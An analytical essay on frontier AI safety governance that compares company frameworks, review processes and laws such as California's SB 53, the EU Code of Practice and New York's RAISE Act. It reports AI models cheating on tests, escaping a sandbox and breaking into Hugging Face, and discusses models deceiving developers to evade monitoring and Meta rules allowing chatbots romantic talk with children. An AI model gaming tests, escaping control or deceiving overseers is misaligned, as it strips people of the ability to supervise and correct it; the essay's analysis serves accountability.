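The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The report relied on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had heard about the tests from others at the company. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, it confirmed that some of them had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said the board later approved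 the work.

The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's management did not tell the directors about the missed approval, and that one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting.

The review was meant to decide whether a trial was safe enough to begin, and approval afterwards could not do that, even though Microsoft described the tests as small and a small trial is a sensible way to find problems. The case also shows the weakness of relying on a partner to report its own releases to the review body. A developer can reduce the risk by withholding the model from the partner's product until the review is complete. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major partnership contracts, which gives the company a chance to include such a condition.

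### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments, according to internal documents. Until then, human reviewers had normally examined the privacy and social risks of new features. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The plan covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

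Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Current and former employees told NPR that the change would let riskier features through, partly because product teams are not experts in the harms they would be describing.

Automation can make reviews more consistent, because software applies the same rule to every form. It also frees specialists to spend longer on difficult cases. The weak point is deciding which launches are low-risk enough for automated review. If Meta automated 900 of every 1,000 reviews and wrongly classed 1 per cent of those as low-risk, nine risky launches would go ahead without a specialist seeing them. An audit could find such mistakes later, but some users would already have the feature.

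In October 2025 Meta went further, cutting jobs in its risk organisation and telling staff that standardised and automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. These cases concern its company-wide product reviews, not its assessment of frontier models, for which the 2026 framework names senior decision-makers. But the framework relies on the company-wide review to verify that safeguards are in place before launch, so if a product is sent to the wrong kind of review, missing safeguards could go unnoticed even when the model itself was carefully assessed.

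### Meta's chatbot rules on minors

In the third case, the problem was what staff approved, rather than a bypassed or automated review. In August 2025, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although they prohibited some explicit sexual descriptions. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

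Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced new parental controls, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version.

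Several central functions approved these rules, which helped spread the same bad standard across Meta's products. Each function may have checked its own concern, such as legal exposure, and assumed that another had considered whether the conversations were acceptable at all. This is easier with a long document, which a reviewer can approve without reading every example. Meta did not explain in its reply how examples that contradicted its policies had passed so many reviewers.

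Outside scrutiny corrected the rules faster than internal review had, which supports publishing them. Meta now promises to publish a model specification for each frontier model and report how well the model follows it. If the specification includes the detailed examples as well as the general principles, outsiders could object without waiting for a journalist to obtain a leaked copy.

### What central reviewers depend on

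Central reviewers rarely run the tests themselves. They depend on product and research teams to explain what a model can access, how customers will use it and which safeguards will be running. A team may leave out an important fact without meaning to mislead anyone. For example, a team reporting on a chat product may not mention its plan to add a command line a month after launch.

Reviewers can ask for more detailed analysis and outside opinions, but they have to know enough to ask, so the staff who prepare the evidence matter as much as the panel that reads it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even a reorganisation that kept every specialist could weaken review if those specialists began reporting to the managers whose models they assess.

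Outside assessors face a similar problem. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, but that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

Deadlines also limit the changes reviewers can ask for. By the time a Safeguards Report is ready, the company may have announced the product, reserved computing power and promised access to customers. A reviewer who finds a problem in the last week can usually ask only for a delay or a patch, not the different design that was possible six months earlier. OpenAI tries to avoid this by starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has. It also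 has a fast track for the Safety Advisory Group to consider rapidly developing risks.

Most central reviewers must persuade an executive who can overrule them. Their advice can still influence the decision, because an executive who ignores a written warning will find it hard to defend that choice if something goes wrong. But this works only if the warning remains in a record that the board, an investigator or the public can eventually read.

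## What laws and outside assessors compare

A regulator usually has to judge a release from documents. It can tell whether a developer treated two products alike, or whether two developers followed similar rules, only if "frontier model" and "severe harm" mean the same thing in every report. The reports have to be due at a fixed point, such as before release, because one written three months later can draw on evidence the developer didn't have when it decided. If the developer departed from its own rule, the regulator needs the reason in writing. It also needs tests that someone else could repeat, since two scores of 60 per cent aren't comparable if one company gave its model a single attempt and another allowed ten.

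California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice each supply some of this. New York's RAISE Act will too, starting in January 2027.

### What California and the EU make uniform

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter.

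| Question | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer | The developer, but they must be measurable and include one the model has not reached |
| When is a report due? | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | By the time the model goes on the market, then every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
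| Who can read it? | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office in full, and the public in summary if needed to manage the risk |
| How must the developer test? | Not specified | With rigorous, reproducible methods that match likely attackers and expected uses |

California law sets the topics that a safety framework must address but leaves most of the answers to the developer. For example, the framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. A lax threshold can meet this requirement as well as a strict one. But once the developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

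The law gives everyone the same definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

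The compute threshold is just as uniform but harder to check. It includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing training into stages. But the law doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used. If a company releases a small model without a report, an outsider can't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company broke the law. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

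California's reports are also a weak source for comparing deployments. They must list a model's intended uses and its "generally applicable" restrictions, so a developer could describe the public version accurately and omit the exceptions it makes for vetted users. The EU code is much better for this comparison because it requires the developer to tell the AI Office which versions of the model it offers or uses, and how their safeguards and risks differ. For a model like Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with the less restricted Mythos 5, the AI Office would learn about both sets of safeguards.

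The code also requires testers to use at least the elicitation methods that a relevant attacker could use, and to give the model tools like those that customers will have. Developers must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see more than the score. The code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. It does not prescribe a common test or passing score, so two companies can follow it carefully and still produce scores that can't be compared.

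A developer that follows the code has to assess its own framework at least once a year and record each time it did not follow the framework and why. California law does not require a similar record of exceptions, but it does require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, and to explain the nature of any redactions and the reasons for them.

### Modified models

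California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase. Each large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model qualifies. The companies' differing rules for updates therefore become part of the legal test, and two developers could make the same change to similar models but have different reporting duties.

The EU code is more specific. A developer must update its report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power while the model runs, and a material change in how products use the model. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to sell the result, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before selling it. A new command-line interface can therefore require a new assessment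 even if the model's weights are the same. The developer judges whether a change is material and can reuse any parts of the old assessment that remain appropriate.

The code also has a lighter set of duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
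- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

The developer applies these conditions separately to each risk. Suppose its reference model is a chatbot that scored 70 on a hacking benchmark and 60 on a biology benchmark. A cheaper model scores 66 and 58, but the developer plans to give it a command line. The cheaper model could count as similarly safe for biology. For cyberattacks, the command line might make it more dangerous than the chatbot despite its lower score, in which case it would fail the third condition.

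A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. A FAR.AI talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes the rule as one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the frontier.

OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that a stronger model already existed. Under the code, a developer can still decide not to publish a summary for such a model, but it has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, which can then check the argument even though the public can't.

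The rule also limits how far small changes can add up. A reference model must normally have had a full assessment, so a developer can't keep comparing each new model with the last one it exempted. However, any model already on the market when the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code. Those models are now far behind the frontier, so this exception mainly helps small models. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

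### Internal use and incidents

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that only staff use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company that reported every six months could still comply, but the state would see fewer of the changes to a model under rapid development.

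The EU code covers a model's whole life, including development and internal use, and requires lighter evaluations during that time. But the full report is due when the model goes on the market. The EU therefore gets more detail than California about a released model, but may get it after the developer's staff have used the model for months.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

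KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, partly because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But KQED's conclusion is probably right, since the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and nobody was hurt.

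The EU code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. The Hugging Face break-in appears to qualify, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The event could therefore appear in Europe's records but not California's, which would make OpenAI's safety record look different to the two regulators.

### New York's RAISE Act

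New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish a framework and follow it.

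Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill closer to California's law. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that the New York act includes both the 10^26 threshold and the rule for counting later training. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is a weak limit for a model anyone can use online.

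The main difference between the California and New York laws may be who can define what they leave unclear. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covers, but the legislature removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If that authority extends to terms such as "substantially modified", the office could set a common test for all covered developers, while California relies on each company to set its own.

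Under Hochul's agreement with the legislature, a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated company can describe the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is sensible for open-weight models, whose developers may learn of an attack from the news, but it means that reports of similar incidents could contain very different amounts of evidence.

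### The federal process and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 later that month, while the details of the process were still unsettled. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it then restricted the first release to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities those partners' details. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such government access should not become permanent. Sam Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

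On 12 June, the government ordered, rather than asked, Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its frontier models, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. This was presumably because the government cared more about who would use the model than about how the product was filtered.

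With a period of up to 30 days before release, the government could compare models at the same stage. But the comparison would leave out developers that decline to take part. The public would also need to see the tests and the reasons for any restrictions to judge whether the government treated companies consistently. In June, outsiders could see that OpenAI and Anthropic faced different measures but had little way to tell whether the companies' models posed different risks.

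### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California and EU rules. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Models covered by the California and EU rules |
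| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks with defined levels | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Rule at the top level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No separate rule, but the residual risk must be acceptable |

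For cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical, so someone checking a cyber rating can move between the documents fairly easily. Loss of control is harder to compare because the definitions differ. In the Preparedness Framework, a model is High for self-improvement if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. In the governance framework, a model at Tier 2 for loss of control performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection. A model could therefore be High for self-improvement without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

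OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation because the company thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. However, the EU code requires developers to define measurable tiers for four risks, including manipulation. The framework is only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU. The full version may contain these tiers, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI has met the requirement.

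There are similar gaps between the document and California's law:

- **Modified models:** The law requires a framework to explain when a model is "substantially modified". OpenAI gives a rule for updating reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act, but does not define California's term. It could argue that one rule serves for both.
- **Internal use:** The law covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general. OpenAI applies the document to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. An employee who used an unrestricted model to plan an attack would create a different kind of risk.
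- **Injuries:** The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the total of 50. OpenAI mentions only deaths in its example, though it also adopts the statutory definition by reference.

None of this proves that OpenAI has broken the law. The larger problem is that it is unclear which of its promises are legally binding. OpenAI names the governance framework as its official framework under California's law, and that document does not contain the promise to halt development of a Critical model. But OpenAI also writes that the governance framework and the older Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. A lawyer could argue that at least part of the Preparedness Framework is binding too. If the courts disagreed, OpenAI could break some of its strictest promises without violating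 this part of the law.

Keeping separate documents lets OpenAI use its own policy to try out ideas that no law requires, without risking a penalty whenever one proves unworkable. A single compliance document for several laws is also easier to check than one for each law. OpenAI could keep these benefits and remove much of the doubt by publishing a table that matches each High or Critical rule to a tier and marks the rules it considers legally binding.

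### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over what a framework requires had already arisen in February 2026, before the governance framework existed. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first High model for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by not putting in place the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

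OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

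The interpretation mattered because OpenAI monitored staff use of the model only after the fact, and the system card acknowledges that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. If the framework did require such a report for this model, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it had complied.

Even under OpenAI's reading, the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some results in the system card pointed towards more autonomy. The model solved 80 per cent of the scenarios in simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after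 tens of hours. But in Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, and it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a safety policy. A model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to sabotage the company than one that can work for days. But OpenAI published this reading when it released the model, almost ten months after the framework took effect. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the original wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

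California's law makes this kind of disagreement a legal question. It excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable, but it has no matching exception for failing to comply with the framework itself. OpenAI's sincere belief in its interpretation might therefore protect it from liability for its statements about GPT-5.3-Codex, but not necessarily for any failure to follow its framework. A court would also have to decide whether the note in the system card explained the rule or changed it, because a material change would have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification.

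The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the clause. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A court may find even that requirement hard to enforce if the plan has two plausible meanings.

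The argument resumed in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, also reported a dispute over whether the models had reached Critical. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition suggested they had, but he noted that it refers to attacks using flaws "of all severity levels", which might require deeper control over a computer than the models had gained. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

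### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

Outside assessors can apply one standard to every company without waiting for a court. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see the basis for any score they disagree with.

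Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

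The last column separates practices that companies have chosen not to adopt from those that no company has yet committed to. Governance has the largest gap, and companies can close much of it by copying practices from one another or from older industries. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

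Stelling and colleagues found several weaknesses in nearly all the frameworks. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks they had not already listed. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. California's rule on justifying changes now partly addresses this problem.

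The researchers scored whether a commitment appeared in a framework's text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that a framework prevents a third of the danger. A company that monitors its models carefully but promises little would score badly. The researchers also compared the companies with mature industries, and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a new field. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all revised their frameworks since, so the scores no longer describe their current policies.

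In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with the EU code's rules on decision-making. Comparisons like this can show that one company has promised more than another, but not whether a company applies its promises equally to a chat app and an API, because both products have the same framework and would get the same score.

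### What tests of the models could add

Testing models can reveal differences that do not appear in a framework's text. In a hypothetical example, an assessor gives the same 25 tasks to a developer's flagship model and to one of its cheaper models. The flagship model cheats on 2 tasks, for instance by looking up the answers, and the cheaper model cheats on 15. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, so a customer could not assume that the developer's models all behave alike.

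The result would not show that the developer had applied its safety framework inconsistently. The framework is meant to limit severe risks, and a model that cheats on a coding task may be far below a capability threshold. The developer could have followed the same procedure for both models and accepted the less reliable one because it was less capable of serious harm.

Cheating can still matter for severe risks, since the Hugging Face break-in began as an attempt to cheat on a test. A regulator would therefore want to see each model's cheating rate alongside its capabilities. Frequent cheating by a weak model may be mostly a nuisance, and a model that is good at hacking could be more dangerous even if it cheats much less often.

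Twenty-five tasks would also cover only a small part of what customers do. Running each task hundreds of times would give a more precise rate for those tasks, but no information about others. Developers who learned the tasks could train their models to do well on them. To make this harder, the assessor could keep some tasks secret and repeat them with each new version.

Comparing different models does not show how much one model's behaviour changes from product to product. The assessor could test this by running the same tasks on one model in a chat app, a coding tool and an API, first with identical tools and then with the tools each product normally provides. If the cheating rate rose only in the second round, the tools would be the likely cause. If the rate differed between products in the first round, the assessor would have reason to ask the developer which instructions or safeguards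 varied between them, and why.

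## How much discretion a framework should leave

When an assessor asks why two products have different safeguards, the developer can point to a rule that required the difference or to a judgement that someone made. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and principles. Anyone with the records can check whether a company followed a rule such as "Allow ten attempts at each exercise". A principle such as "Test the model as a capable attacker would" still makes sense after attackers change their methods, but the company has to decide what it means in each case. Safety frameworks contain both, and Anthropic's in particular has moved towards principles.

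### The case for adaptation

Much of the case for discretion rests on the differences between deployments. A company that applied its strictest safeguards everywhere would block a lot of harmless work, and a rule written for chatbots might not cover an agent. Google calls its approach "proportionality" and weighs each safeguard against the expected impact of the model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

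Anthropic has dropped several fixed rules. Its early policy set the computing power for elicitation at 1 per cent and required a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements in October 2024, after finding that new research could make specific methods obsolete and that the science could not justify a precise buffer. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

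A rule that requires stricter safeguards once a model crosses a threshold can't settle what to do when nobody knows whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic had this problem by February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

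Meta makes a similar argument about training. It used to teach its models to handle sensitive scenarios one by one, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as difficult to scale. For Muse Spark, it wrote general principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them, so that the model could cope with situations nobody had foreseen. The argument applies less well to companies, because Meta can run a model through thousands of tests to see how it applies a principle, while outsiders see each of Meta's own decisions once, if at all.

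### The case for fixed rules

Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way. The researchers accept that such wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own work than to holding it to account. They add that an explicit risk limit is useful even if the company later changes it, because outsiders can see the change.

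The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no standard outside audit of the frameworks.

Fixed rules also help safety staff inside the company. A product manager has nothing to negotiate if every public product must have the biology classifier, but if the rule only requires "appropriate" safeguards, the manager can reopen the question at each launch, citing a deadline and a revenue forecast. Some of the best evidence for fixed rules comes from Anthropic. Although it has since given up some of its own, the company credits its old policy, which made certain safeguards a condition of release, with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers.

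Case-by-case decisions also hide the total risk. Suppose each customer account with relaxed safeguards has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. One exemption looks harmless, but with 100 exemptions the chance that someone steals at least one account within a year is about 63 per cent, assuming the thefts are independent.

Commercial pressure also tends to push exceptions toward weaker standards. Companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and when one lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes between versions of safety frameworks, gives examples of weakened commitments. In one framework, a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".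 In 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards, without explanation. These examples illustrate the study's method, so they do not show how common such weakening is.

Discretion can also make a company more careful. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's November pause on new releases both seem to have gone beyond what their frameworks required. But these cases only support letting a company be stricter than its own rules, and a framework can allow that while still forbidding the company to be laxer.

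### Meta drops "stop"

Meta's 2026 rewrite looks at first like a clear retreat. The table compares it with the original framework, Meta (2025).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: test | Model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Same test for deployment, or continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
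| Critical: action | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Critical: access | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| High: test | "Significant uplift" towards an attack | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
| High: action | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| High: access | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" and security protections |

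What Meta may do has changed less than the new labels suggest. Under the 2025 text, "do not release" meant that Meta had to reduce the risk to moderate before release, and "stop" lasted until it found adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 text, Meta can continue developing a critical model only after it completes its risk assessments and shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", which in practice should also require a pause. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after rating its cyber risk "high" before safeguards, and could probably have justified that decision under either version.

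The change to the tests is partly an improvement. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had complained that "uniquely" was unclear in the 2025 framework. A company could have argued, for example, that its model did not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model could do the same. Meta now defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome, a much lower bar than being the essential one.

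This change may not have lowered the bar much for the high rating, although Meta's change log gives the impression that it lowered the bar for both ratings. "Uniquely enable" had defined only the critical rating, while the high rating already depended on "significant uplift", which may not be very different from a substantial contribution. The clearest tightening is that a model can now be rated critical because of what it might do during development.

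Meta's change to the access rules is a real loss, because an auditor could check whether only a core research team had access to a model but could hardly judge whether access controls were "heightened" enough. Meta may have wanted to avoid a rule that would stop a large team from working on a model it planned to release, but it has not said so. It promises to justify changes in its change log, but there it describes the new labels without giving a reason for them. In its public announcement, Meta called the framework "more rigorous" and did not mention that it had removed "stop".

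A critic could object that the label matters even if the conditions under it are similar. Staff would take "stop" to mean that work halts unless someone proves the model is safe, while "develop with mitigations" suggests that work will continue and only the safeguards are undecided. Meta could reply that its lower threshold will bring more models under the safeguards. Both points are reasonable, and Meta could address both by keeping the new tests and restoring "stop" as the default.

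### OpenAI's competitor clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company lower its safeguards in an area of capability if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. To lower them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

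Suppose OpenAI's product blocks 98 per cent of dangerous biology requests, and an equally capable rival blocks 60 per cent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 65 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. How much this would raise the overall risk depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. With one independent attempt on each product, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 41 to 61 per cent. If the rival allows ten independent attempts, the attacker already has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding there and gains almost nothing from OpenAI's change.

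The condition on overall risk could therefore be demanding if OpenAI does this kind of analysis honestly. OpenAI would have to know how quickly the rival bans attackers, how capable each model is, and who can access it.

Stelling and colleagues object that companies which measure risk against their competitors could gradually weaken their standards together. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this. If every developer followed the same clause, none could use it to fall below the least careful company, though all of them could move close to that level. A developer without such a clause could still go lower, which the others could then use to justify lowering their own standards. If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to stay ahead of them, but the clause does not specify what happens if the rival withdraws its model.

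In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company welcomes the conditions but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. The critic's larger complaint is that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without saying how much is sufficient. If the normal standard is that vague, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards without using the clause. But the critic also sees an advantage in the clause, because a company with an official way to admit that its safeguards have become weaker may be less tempted to hide it.

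Google allows a similar comparison with fewer conditions. When deciding whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it can consider other public models' capabilities and safeguards. If a similar model has few safeguards, Google considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. For security, it can be enough to match the protection that other developers give similar models. Google's rule for accepting risk does not require it to announce that it relied on a rival's weak safeguards, or to remain safer than the rival. OpenAI's clause has drawn more criticism, partly because its terms are more explicit.

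### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations sometimes go much further than the plans. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. For AI systems that automate research, it plans to record and analyse all its critical development work, but it recommends controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass.

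Anthropic's argument about a careful company stopping alone explains part of this change. Anthropic also doubts that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

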